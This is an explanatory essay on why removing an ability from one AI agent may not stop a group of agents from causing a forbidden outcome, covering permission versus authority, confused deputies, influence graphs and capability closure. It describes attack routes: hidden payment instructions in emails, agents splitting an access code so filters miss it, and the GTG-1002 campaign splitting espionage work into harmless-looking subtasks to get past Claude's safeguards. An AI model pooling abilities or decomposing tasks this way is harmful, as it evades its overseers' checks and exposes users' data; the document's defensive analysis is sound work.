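# Removing abilities from AI agents and checking what groups of them can still do

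## What it means to remove an ability from one agent in a group

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, now usually with a language model, and carries them out through software tools. Companies run agents in groups, where one might look things up in a database, another send email, and a third write and run code. To prevent a particular harm, an operator will often begin by removing an ability from one agent. It is fairly easy to check whether that agent can still cause the harm alone, but the group may well still be able to cause it. Computer scientists were working on a version of this problem by the 1970s, for ordinary programs that shared one machine, and much of the vocabulary for AI agents comes from that work.

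### How agents act and how they connect

A language model by itself only produces text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a model that works for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of that loop. The host, which is the software that runs the model, shows the model a list of tools. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the recipient and body of an email. The host executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. The model therefore never contacts the mail server itself, and an operator can have the host refuse a request whatever the model has written.

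Agents connect in several ways. An orchestrator agent may split a task among sub-agents. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, sub-agents return their results to the agent that started them, while members of an "agent team" message each other directly and can share a task list. Team members do not get separate working copies of the project, so Anthropic advises users to assign each member different files. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two other patterns. A triage agent can hand a customer over to a billing or refund agent, or a manager agent can call specialists as tools and keep responsibility for the final answer.

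Each of these links is a channel, meaning any route by which one agent can affect another. Messages, shared files, queues and approvals are all channels. Running the same model in two agents does not create a channel between them. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) examines systems in which each agent has its own input and its own call to the model, and information passes between agents only through messages, stored records and handoffs.

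### What an operator can take away

An operator can remove a tool, a permission or a channel. Removing a tool takes it off the list given to the model. Removing a permission cancels a right recorded in the system, such as an account's right to send mail outside the company.

Either removal can happen without the other. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes choosing which tools to expose from deciding whether to allow a particular call with its particular values. If a refund tool accepts any well-formed amount and destination, an agent with that tool can send a refund anywhere unless something else checks the call. None of the three agent frameworks in the paper's audit made such a check by default. Conversely, an agent that has lost its mail tool but kept the mail account's password may be able to send mail through another tool that opens network connections.

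Removing a channel means cutting a message route or separating a shared store. Channels are easy to overlook because many exist for some other purpose. In their 1975 survey of computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared between users could carry information between them, and advised designers to keep such mechanisms few.

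Any of these removals can also be conditional. An operator might let an agent send external mail only until the agent opens a customer record.

### A records agent, a mail agent and a code agent

Suppose a company runs three agents. The records agent, R, can read customer records and send external mail. The mail agent, M, can also send external mail but has no access to the records. The code agent, C, can run code and has network access. All three can message one another. No set of agents is supposed to bring about the forbidden outcome, which is a customer record leaving the company. The agents also have a legitimate task, mailing out a monthly summary built from the records.

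At the start, R can cause the forbidden outcome alone by opening a record and mailing it, so the operator takes external mail away from R. R can still read a record but can no longer send it outside by itself. However, R can put the record in a message to M, and M can mail it. A log would contain only permitted actions, because R is allowed to read records and send messages, and M is allowed to send mail. The coalition of R and M can therefore still cause the forbidden outcome. A coalition is any set of agents whose abilities an analyst considers together, whether or not the agents intend to cooperate.

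Cutting the channel from R to M would close this route. It would also interfere with the monthly summary, which R has to send to M now that R cannot mail it.

### Permission and authority

In computer security, the standard terms for what R is allowed to do and what R can bring about are permission and authority. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on how separately written programs can cooperate safely, distinguishes the two. A program's permissions cover the actions it may perform on things it can reach directly. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined both terms in a small programming calculus.

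Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and a system's password file. Alice has permission to write to the file, while Bob only has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends to the file, then Bob has authority to write to it. His authority depends on his permission to message Alice, her permission to write to the file, and her behavior. For mailing records outside, R is in Bob's position and M is in Alice's. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, has an earlier version of the example in which Bob cannot read the file but Alice sends him copies of its text. For reading the records, M is in that Bob's position. So after the removal, R has authority to mail records outside and M has authority to read them, though neither has the corresponding permission.

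Saltzer and Schroeder had already seen part of the difficulty. They wrote that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a file, one has to ask whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on. These questions cover only permissions, so they would miss a colleague with legitimate access who passes the contents on to O'Hara. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrated on direct access but conceded that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to treat indirect access separately.

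Miller compares several ways to check a rule of the form "Bob must never reach this", and they differ in how much they miss. Four of them, applied to R after the operator has taken away its external mail, give these answers:

| What the analyst works out | What it takes | Can R get a record out by mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Reading the settings | No (the route through M is missed) |
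| Authority, judged from permissions alone | Following every permitted link and assuming the worst of every program | Possibly, through M |
| Authority, judged from permissions and known behaviour | The same, plus reliable facts about how some programs behave | Possibly, unless something reliable limits what M sends |
| Actual eventual authority | Predicting what every program will do | Intractable |

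Miller writes the relation between the last three as EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA. Eventual authority (EA) lies inside the estimate that uses behaviour (BA), which lies inside the estimate based only on permissions and their layout (TA). Both estimates include every real route but may also include routes that aren't real, so using the cruder one, TA, is safe but rules out many harmless arrangements. Miller considers only open, rule-abiding interaction and leaves out covert channels, where programs signal through side effects that nobody designed for communication.

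The middle estimate is attractive but hard to use with language models, because it gives credit for good behaviour only where an analyst knows what a program will do. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model's refusals are probabilistic. A model that correctly refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time still fails to refuse them 1% of the time, which an attacker can exploit. An instruction telling M never to mail customer records is therefore a weak reason to leave the route out of the analysis. An ordinary program that inspects M's outgoing mail and blocks anything except the finished summary would be a much better reason.

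### Least privilege

The usual advice for deciding what R and M should hold is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a recent failure that illustrates the first reason. An agent that sorted incoming issues for the coding tool Cline shared broad credentials with the project's release system, although sorting issues did not require the right to publish anything. When an attacker compromised the agent, the result was an unauthorized release of software with millions of users.

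The rule is harder to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs in advance, but the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user has just typed. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and the system has to work them out when the model has already been given text from the web page, which may be hostile. Surapani and colleagues argue that the rule has to hold at several levels at once: which tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

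Even a careful application can leave the forbidden outcome possible. R needs to read records to write the summary, and M needs to send mail to deliver it. Once R has lost external mail, each agent has roughly the abilities its job requires, but the two together can still leak a record. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about a single agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, though neither step alone breaks a rule.

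Miller thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle meant least permission or least authority, and saw an enormous difference between them. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the narrower kind of grant with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command `cp` receives two file names and must open the files itself, so it has to run with the user's power to open any file the user might name. The command `cat` needs access only to the two files when the user's shell opens them and passes them in, though on ordinary systems it still runs with the user's full authority. A version of M built like `cat` would receive one approved summary and one fixed list of recipients. It would have no general right to send mail for R to borrow.

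### The confused deputy

M's position in the leak is also an old one. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler, the program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it a licence to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the company lost its billing information.

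The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler had that right for a different purpose and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy argues that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since other sensitive files sat beside it and administrators could add more. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program pick one of its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler an output file only by handing over a right the user already had.

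After the removal, M is a deputy of this kind. It has the right to send external mail, and R, which has lost that right, can ask M to send mail for it. Surapani and colleagues describe three changes since Hardy's compiler. The deputy now decides by running a model whose answer depends on the wording of its input, authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, and the harmful request may arrive inside an email or document that an agent was only meant to read. In their worked example, a user lets an orchestrator summarize invoices. One message contains a hidden request for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays.

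### Three ways an outcome survives a removal

After a removal, a group can still reach a forbidden outcome through deliberate cooperation, unwitting help, or a substitute tool. In deliberate cooperation, both agents choose their steps to reach the outcome. R sends the record so that M will mail it, and M mails it to reach the same outcome. Agents cooperating this way can also divide the material between them. In a small example from *Deny Without Disabling*, one agent contributes 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. The protected object is the complete code, so a filter that checks each contribution for it finds nothing.

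An agent can unwittingly help another without sharing its aim. M receives a file and an address, and its job is to send files to addresses. Nothing in the request marks the contents as forbidden. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, studies delegation where nobody is hostile, and starts from the observation that a delegated goal is separate from the limits on it. A user may tell R to use the records for the summary and keep them inside the company. If R passes on only "send this to the auditor", M receives the goal without the limit. This loss of a user's limits as a task moves between agents is called authorization drift.

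A log may not show whether M is cooperating or only obeying. The difference doesn't affect what R and M can reach together, since their permissions are the same in either case, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. Passing the user's limits along with the task may be enough if M would respect them, but it does little if M is already working toward the leak.

An agent that loses one tool may be able to reach the same outcome with another, without help from a second agent. In the running case, C could use its network access to send a record out of the company without any mail tool, and R could do the same alone if someone gave it a similar tool. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured this effect in real coding agents. They listed 599 outcomes that ought to require authority, such as reading a credentials file, and worked out which participants could bring about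 each one under different settings. OpenCode, one of the agents, has a Plan mode that blocks its main agent from ordinary use of the built-in file editor. All 537 outcomes that were reachable in the normal Build mode remained reachable in Plan mode, each by one participant acting alone, because the main agent kept the command line and could also delegate to sub-agents that had it. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a Plan mode that removes the command line, and its count fell from 552 to 76. These figures record what was possible, not how often an agent would do it, and any route that Chen and colleagues missed could only raise them.

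## Listing forbidden outcomes, abilities and channels

The rule "R must not use the mail tool" is easy to enforce, but it does not keep customer records inside the company, because a record can still leave through M's mail or C's network connection. A rule that names the result, "no customer record may be outside the company", also covers those routes. The operator can then list what each agent can do directly and every way one agent can affect another. Any calculation of what groups can reach starts from these lists, so it will miss any channel left off them.

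### Forbidden outcomes as states of the world

Safety engineers have a procedure for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas explain for practitioners in *STPA Handbook* (2018). It begins with losses, such as injury to people or failure of a mission. Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, reprints the handbook's advice that losses should not refer to individual components or specific causes. The analyst then looks for hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, defines these as system states that lead to losses under worst-case conditions, and turns each one into a constraint that the system must not enter that state. For the company with three agents, the loss, hazard and constraint can all be stated without mentioning mail. The loss is customers' privacy, the hazard is a customer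 record somewhere outsiders can read it, and the constraint is that no record may ever be there.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books a clinic appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as intended. To anticipate failures like this, the analyst lists the people affected, what each of them values, and which system behaviors would threaten it. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, which leads to two requirements that software can check. The first is that no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. The second is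 that every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. Without the second requirement, the operator could meet the first by removing the agent's ability to send email.

A list of forbidden tools is a poor substitute for a list of forbidden outcomes because agents switch tools. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) studied agents that reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the researchers removed the specialized command-line utilities that the agents tended to use, success rates did not change significantly. The agents wrote general-purpose code instead, and only 2 of 46 programs at one setting and 1 of 50 at another still called such a utility. A log of tool use would have made a ban on those utilities look effective, even though the agents succeeded about as often as before.

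### Listing what each agent can do

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests a useful set of headings: reading and writing files, running shell commands, using the network, sending messages, using credentials, and calling other tools. Under each heading, the operator should record what an agent holds, whether or not the agent normally uses it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from the code-hosting site GitHub. Signing in with one common kind of access token gives an agent roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, for every repository the user can access. The same paper cites a cloud vendor's finding that identities used only 1% of their permissions. An inventory compiled from activity logs would therefore omit nearly all of those permissions.

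A general tool such as a shell needs more than one line in the list, because it can read and change files, open network connections and start other programs, up to the limits of the account and sandbox in which it runs. C's entry should therefore include every file, stored password and outside address that C's code can reach, rather than just "can run code". The shell's range of abilities is also why OpenCode's Plan mode, which left the command line in place, achieved so little.

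Tool descriptions often give too little detail for this work. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard whose annotations are minimal and optional, as Doshi and colleagues point out. They propose requiring every tool to declare whether it can read, write or execute, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A declaration from an unknown vendor could still be false. One alternative is to check the tool directly, as in AgenTRIM, a system described by Surapani and colleagues that reconstructs and verifies tools' interfaces before the agents run.

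The list of agents can also go out of date, because some agents create sub-agents while they work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, recommends that operators keep a registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents running, and deny access to any agent not in the registry. It also recommends STPA, on the grounds that risks in these systems often come from interactions between components.

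### Listing channels and approvals

An agent can affect another by approving an action as well as by sending a message. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) draws separate maps of who can send messages to whom, who can authorize an action, and who can request its execution. In its reimbursement example, an agent can pass on a claim that a payment has been approved without having the right to sign the approval or trigger the payment. An operator who maps only messages and tools would leave out the right to sign. Approval rights may become more common, since the Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well when the stakes are high.

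Suppose that the company's three agents also share a folder for drafts, and that M approves C's requests to connect to new outside addresses. After the operator has taken external mail from R, the inventory might look like this:

| Ability or channel | R | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Read | None | None |
| External mail | Removed | Send | None |
| Code and network | None | None | Run code, connect to approved addresses |
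| Direct messages | Send and receive | Send and receive | Send and receive |
| Drafts folder | Write | Read | Read and write |
| C's access to new addresses | None | Approve | Request |

If the operator cut direct messages between R and M, R could still leave a record in the drafts folder for M to mail. M is also part of C's route out of the company, although M cannot run code or open a network connection itself.

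Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) gives a systematic way to find covert channels in shared resources, such as signals that one program sends another by locking and unlocking a file. The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's contents or whether it is locked, and a column for each operation. Each cell records whether the operation reads or modifies the attribute. The analyst then adds indirect reads. For example, if logging in reads the password file and updates the list of active users, an operation that reads the list may reveal something about the passwords, so the analyst marks that operation as reading the password file too. An attribute whose row shows both a read and a modification is only a possible channel. The sender must also be able to change the attribute, the receiver must be able to notice the change, and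 the two must have some way to start and order the exchange. Kemmerer wrote that finding a scenario for this last condition takes imagination and insight into the system.

The table can only be as complete as the description it is based on. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis*, published by the US government in 1993, compares an analysis of the Secure Xenix operating system based on its reference manuals with one based on its source code. Analysts using the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one internal variable and a third for another. Tool descriptions are the closest equivalent to those manuals for agents, so a table based on them is likely to have similar gaps.

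### From a list to an influence graph

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, turns such lists into a graph that a program can search. The theory starts with a measure of how far apart two actions are. The analyst arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its main branches at depth 1, then divisions, departments and single resources. For two actions on different resources, the distance is

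d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2. Each resource gets its multiplier from labels on it and on the units above it, which record whether approval or access is at stake and whether confidentiality or integrity is. The pair takes the larger of its two multipliers. One more level of depth divides the distance by four, while labels can at most double it, so sensitivity never outweighs a level of the hierarchy. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero, even if one reads a file and the other deletes it.

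Two agents can influence each other only if they "meet". Agent U meets agent V if U can write to a resource that V can read, such as a queue. This kind of meeting is one-way. If two agents can message each other directly, Parisel counts a meeting in both directions, even when one only hands out tasks, because the reply can carry instructions or hostile text back.

A meeting becomes an arc in the graph if the pair's influence potential is at least θ, a threshold the company sets. For a meeting at a shared resource, the potential is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For direct messaging, it is the largest distance between any action of one agent and any action of the other. Two agents that share the queue are therefore in contact, but whether that contact becomes an arc depends on their other permissions.

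An agent's effective autonomy is the union of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arcs. If R, which can read records, has an arc to M, which can send external mail, R's effective autonomy includes both actions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) instead uses the intersection, allowing a chain of agents only the tools that every agent in it holds, so a chain of R and M could do neither. A system would have to enforce this rule at run time, whereas Parisel's union is a worst-case estimate of what the agents might do without it.

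A system satisfies least autonomy if it passes three checks. No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy may be further apart than a budget, which the company sets separately from θ. Every arc must be on a list of permitted influences. And no set of agents may satisfy what Parisel calls the collusion predicate, which holds if the set contains two different agents, U and V, that meet any one of these conditions:

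- **Authorization composition:** U holds an approval right that can open a resource within V's access, and U can reach V in the graph.
- **Decision manipulation:** U holds such a right, and V can reach U.
- **Cross-domain exposure:** U can reach V, and their effective autonomy extends into two domains that company policy keeps apart, U's into one and V's into the other.

Despite its name, the predicate can flag agents that have no intent to collude. It can flag a pair for cross-domain exposure even if only one of them has sensitive permissions. For example, if V alone can act in both domains, a harmless agent that can reach V inherits V's actions.

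### The worked example

Parisel's example has ten agents in a company with two main branches, Operations and Corporate. Finance and Engineering are divisions of Operations, so the smallest unit containing both is Operations, at depth 1. The most sensitive resources have a multiplier of 1.75, so the distance between Finance and Engineering is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which Parisel uses as θ. The distance between Operations and Corporate is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. Inside Finance, the distance is about 0.055 between departments and 0.014 within a department. The budget is 0.5.

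In one of the pairs, for example, an agent in Finance can write to wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorizations. A second agent can read that queue and a release manifest in Engineering. Both can access the queue, and the largest distance between what the first can write to and what the second can read is 0.21875, from wire transfers to the manifest. This equals θ, so there is an arc between the agents. The queue also controls access to the manifest, so the pair satisfies authorization composition.

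The full results are below. The names are descriptive, since the original uses symbols.

| Agents | Arc (influence potential) | Largest distance in effective autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit agent, alone | None | 0.875 | Over budget |
| Rate-feed agent → signing-key agent | 0.21875 | 0.21875 for both | Pass |
| Settlement agent → build agent | 0.875 | 0.875 and 0.21875 | Settlement agent over budget |
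| Wire-transfer agent → manifest agent | 0.21875 | 0.21875 for both | Authorization composition |
| Requesting agent → deciding agent | 0.21875 | 0.21875 for both | Decision manipulation |
| Bulletin reader, alone | None | 0 | Pass |

The most interesting pair is the agent that requests a release and the agent that decides whether to grant it. The requester writes evidence into a review queue that the decider reads before deciding, so the requester can influence the decision about its own access. Each agent is well within the budget, so checking them individually would find nothing wrong.

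Both agents that exceed the budget do so through their own permissions alone. The audit agent can write audit evidence in Operations and read legal documents in Corporate, and the settlement agent can write in both branches. An operator could find both violations without drawing a graph, so the graph is useful in this example only for the two collusion findings. The example also leaves parts of the theory untested, because every arc is on the permitted list, no domains have to stay apart, and no agents message each other directly.

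### How far to trust the screen

The results depend heavily on the threshold θ. Three of the four arcs have a potential exactly equal to θ, so raising it by any amount would remove those arcs and both collusion findings. Parisel acknowledges that setting θ is a policy choice and asks companies to record their reasons for it. Someone also has to supply and maintain the hierarchy, labels, approval relations and separated domains used as inputs.

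Parisel describes the method as conservative, and it mostly is, but the threshold can also hide real routes. The deciding agent can read a deployment policy in Engineering, and the long distance from there to the requester's market-risk report in Finance produces the arc between the two agents. If an operator applying least privilege removes that reading permission, the largest remaining distance is about 0.055, which is below the threshold, so the arc and the finding of decision manipulation both disappear. The problem remains, because the requester can still write the evidence that the deciding agent reads before ruling on the requester's access.

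The same thing could happen to R and M. If the customer database, the mail system and everything else they can act on belonged to one department, at the same depth as the departments in the example, no distance between those systems could exceed 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016. At Parisel's threshold, R and M would then have no arc between them, even though R can send M a record and M can mail it, so a short distance on an organization chart is weak evidence that two abilities are safe together.

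Setting θ to zero avoids this, because every meeting then produces an arc. Parisel proves that lowering the threshold never removes a collusion finding, so an operator can start at zero and use higher values to decide which findings to examine first. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar but simpler graph, with an edge wherever one party has permission to access or influence another.

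The model produces a great many false alarms. R, M and C can all message one another, so at θ = 0 each inherits the abilities of the other two, and the graph no longer distinguishes between them. The model does not represent filters on content, so the result would be the same even if a reliable filter let M mail only the finished summary. It also does not represent time, so if R could send external mail only until it opened a customer record, the graph would still show R holding both abilities.

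A path in the graph also doesn't show that anything can travel along it. One arc may depend on a queue and the next on a shared folder, with no way to move what arrives in the queue into the folder. The covert-channel guide in *The Rainbow Books* similarly distinguishes potential channels from real ones. It describes a Unix read operation and a Unix write operation that share an internal function. Some information flows inside that function occur only in write mode, so the read operation can never use them, but a static analysis still lists them. To show that a channel is real, the analyst has to find a sequence of steps that works.

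There is still a good case for starting with a screen that flags too much, because a reviewer can dismiss a false route but cannot examine one that was left out. The screen also takes little computation. Parisel's method compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions for n agents with m actions each, or about 25 million pairs for 100 agents with 50 actions each. According to the covert-channel guide, sorting real channels from potential ones took relatively little labor, because there were typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows at the start of the analysis. That may not hold for a team of agents that all message one another, where nearly every pair would need review. Parisel has not measured how many of the method's findings are real, and leaves that to future work.

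One way to avoid false routes is to record only what agents do. The system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) adds an edge to its graph when a call or message occurs. In its example, an agent that reads text messages passes a hostile instruction to an agent that manages settings, and the system adds the second agent to the graph just before that agent tries to uninstall an app. This helps stop an action in progress, but someone deciding what to remove beforehand also needs to know about routes that no agent has used yet. The static list is the better starting point for finding those routes.

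Even a complete list of individual actions would omit effects that require several agents at once, such as assembling an access code when each agent holds only part of it. Effective autonomy misses these effects because it adds up only what each agent can do alone.

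## Computing what agents can reach by pooling their abilities

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) models AI agents with a capability hypergraph, in which an arc can start from several things at once. A single arc can therefore represent that a leak takes both access to a record and a way to send it. An arc in an ordinary graph can't, because it joins only one thing to one other. An analyst can use the model to quickly calculate everything a set of agents could eventually do if they pooled all their abilities. The main theorem is correct, but several of the results around it are wrong, as is a worked example meant to illustrate the theorem.

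### Rules and closure

A capability hypergraph consists of a finite set V of abilities and a finite set of rules. Each rule has the form S → T, where S and T are sets of abilities. The rule fires when every ability in S is present, and all of T then becomes available. For the company with three agents, one rule would be

{read customer records, send external mail} → {record outside the company}

The last item is an outcome rather than an ability, but the model treats the two alike.

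The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that can be reached from A by applying the rules. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and the outputs of every rule whose inputs it contains. To compute it, the analyst starts with A, adds the outputs of every rule whose inputs are already in the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. Closure is monotone, which means that adding to the starting set never removes anything from the closure. If A ⊆ B, then cl(A) ⊆ cl(B). The analyst names a set F of forbidden outcomes, and a set of abilities is safe if its closure contains nothing in F.

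Logicians have long used the same procedure, called forward chaining, to draw conclusions from rules of the form "if p and q, then r". Spera proves that capability hypergraphs match the simplest version of Datalog, a database query language, and acknowledges that the resemblance between the two kinds of rule was already well known. An operator could therefore run the calculation in existing Datalog software.

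### Running the calculation by hand

A worklist algorithm avoids rescanning every rule each time an ability is added. It keeps a queue of abilities still to process and a counter for each rule, which starts at the rule's number of inputs. The algorithm takes an ability from the queue and lowers the counter of every rule that uses it by one. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires, and any outputs not yet reached join the queue. Each ability enters the queue at most once, and a rule with k inputs has its counter lowered at most k times. For n abilities and m rules with at most k inputs and one output each, the work therefore grows no faster than n + mk, written O(n + mk). An analyst can split a rule with several outputs into one rule per output.

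Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the model to customer service at a telecom company. The example has 12 abilities, two of them forbidden: changing a customer's payment method and exporting account data in bulk. It has six rules:

| Rule | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify intent | Read billing, query service catalogue |
| 2 | Classify intent, look up customer | Read payments |
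| 3 | Read billing, check credit eligibility | Apply credit |
| 4 | Query service catalogue, check service eligibility | Provision service |
| 5 | Look up customer | Log dispute, check credit eligibility, check service eligibility |
| 6 | Read billing, read payments | Bulk export (forbidden) |

Suppose an agent starts with only two abilities, classifying what a customer wants and looking up the customer's record. The algorithm then runs as follows:

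| Taken from the queue | Rules that fire | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Classify intent | 1 | Read billing, query service catalogue |
| Look up customer | 2 and 5 | Read payments, log dispute, check credit eligibility, check service eligibility |
| Read billing | None (3 and 6 each lack one input) | Nothing |
| Query service catalogue | None (4 lacks one input) | Nothing |
| Read payments | 6 | Bulk export |
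| Log dispute | None | Nothing |
| Check credit eligibility | 3 | Apply credit |
| Check service eligibility | 4 | Provision service |

No rule uses any of the last three abilities added to the queue as an input, so the run ends. The agent can reach 11 of the 12 abilities, including bulk export, all except changing a payment method.

This contradicts the paper. Spera describes a billing agent, a service agent and a payment agent that are each safe alone, but says the billing and payment agents are unsafe together. All three have the two abilities that the run above started with, so by the paper's rules each can reach bulk export alone. The closures in the paper don't show this because they leave out steps that the rules allow. For example, the billing agent's closure omits the ability to read payments, although rule 2 adds it.

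### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Two sets can each be safe while their union is not, a property that Spera calls the non-compositionality of safety. The telecom agents were meant to illustrate this theorem, which is still true and can be proved with three items and one rule. Let V = {u₁, u₂, f}, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be {u₁, u₂} → {f}. An agent that holds only u₁ cannot fire the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe. Likewise, cl({u₂}) = {u₂} is safe. The union {u₁, u₂} fires the rule, so its closure contains f. If u₁ is reading customer records, u₂ is sending external mail and f is a record outside the company, this is the case of R and M after R has lost its mail tool.

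The proof depends on a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had a single input, anything the union could reach would lie at the end of a chain that began with one ability. An agent with that ability could follow the whole chain alone, so the union of safe sets would always be safe.

A small correction makes the telecom example work as intended. Suppose the billing agent holds four abilities: classifying intent, reading billing, logging disputes and checking credit eligibility. The payment agent holds only the ability to read payments. The billing agent can also query the catalogue and apply a credit, but rule 6 never fires because the agent cannot read payments. The payment agent can reach nothing new by itself, but together the two agents can export accounts in bulk.

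This is elementary mathematics that follows from the meaning of "and", but it matters in practice because it rules out a common way of approving a system, which is to test each agent separately and then deploy them together. Testing every pair would not be enough either. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a danger with three parts: an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out. If a rule requires all three as inputs, any two will pass the test. Checks on single tool calls have the same weakness, as in Surapani and colleagues' example of the agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email.

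Something similar happened in a real attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude for cyber espionage. The group had Claude split the work into subtasks that looked harmless and had other Claude sub-agents carry them out. A hypergraph of tools would not fit the case exactly, because the attackers were getting around safeguards rather than missing permissions. But judging each subtask separately failed for much the same reason.

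Useful outcomes can also depend on combining agents' abilities. In the telecom example, an agent that can query the catalogue and another that can check service eligibility can provision a service together, though neither can alone. Spera suggests using the same closure run to find such outcomes and to check for forbidden ones. This is a sound idea, and it lets an operator who is considering separating two agents see from one calculation what legitimate work the separation would prevent.

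### Minimal unsafe sets

An operator with many agents can list the minimal unsafe sets in advance instead of recomputing a closure for every possible group. A set of abilities is minimally unsafe if it can reach a forbidden outcome but becomes safe when any one ability is removed. In the three-item example, {u₁, u₂} and {f} are both minimally unsafe. Including {f} covers the case where an agent holds the forbidden ability directly.

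Under the coalition criterion, agents with ability sets A₁, …, Aₙ can reach a forbidden outcome together if and only if A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ contains a minimal unsafe set. The "if" direction follows from monotonicity, because adding abilities to an unsafe set cannot make it safe. For the "only if" direction, discarding abilities from an unsafe union one at a time, and keeping only those whose loss would make the set safe, leaves a minimal unsafe set. Once the operator has the full list of minimal unsafe sets, checking a new coalition takes only a series of lookups.

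The criterion fails if the list is incomplete, as it is in the telecom paper. Spera gives two minimal unsafe sets, {read billing, read payments} and {change payment method}, and calls this a complete account of every dangerous combination. The six rules produce three more:

- {bulk export}, for an agent that holds the forbidden ability directly
- {classify intent, read payments}, because rule 1 supplies billing
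- {classify intent, look up customer}, because rules 1 and 2 supply both inputs of rule 6

The gaps affect a session that Spera traces step by step. Near the start, the agents hold only intent classification and customer lookup. The trace lists reading billing and reading payments among the abilities they can reach, but marks the session safe because the check compares the short list only with the abilities they hold. This check works only if the list includes every minimal unsafe set.

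### Taking an ability from one holder

The criterion depends only on the union of the agents' abilities, not on which agent holds each one. When the operator takes external mail away from R, M still has it, so the union for the whole company and its closure do not change. The removal does affect coalitions without M. R alone was unsafe and is now safe, at least with respect to mail.

Taking the ability from every holder may still not be enough, because a rule can produce it again. Let U be the pooled set and a the ability that the operator wants to remove. Taking a from everyone shrinks the group's closure only if a is not in cl(U \ {a}), the set of abilities the agents can reach from everything else they hold. Removing reading payments in the telecom session does not shrink the closure. A payment agent asks to join with intent classification, customer lookup and reading payments. The gate,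 the software that approves new members, removes reading payments because it would complete a listed unsafe set, and admits the agent with the other two abilities. But rule 2 produces reading payments from those two, which other agents in the session hold anyway, so the group can still reach bulk export.

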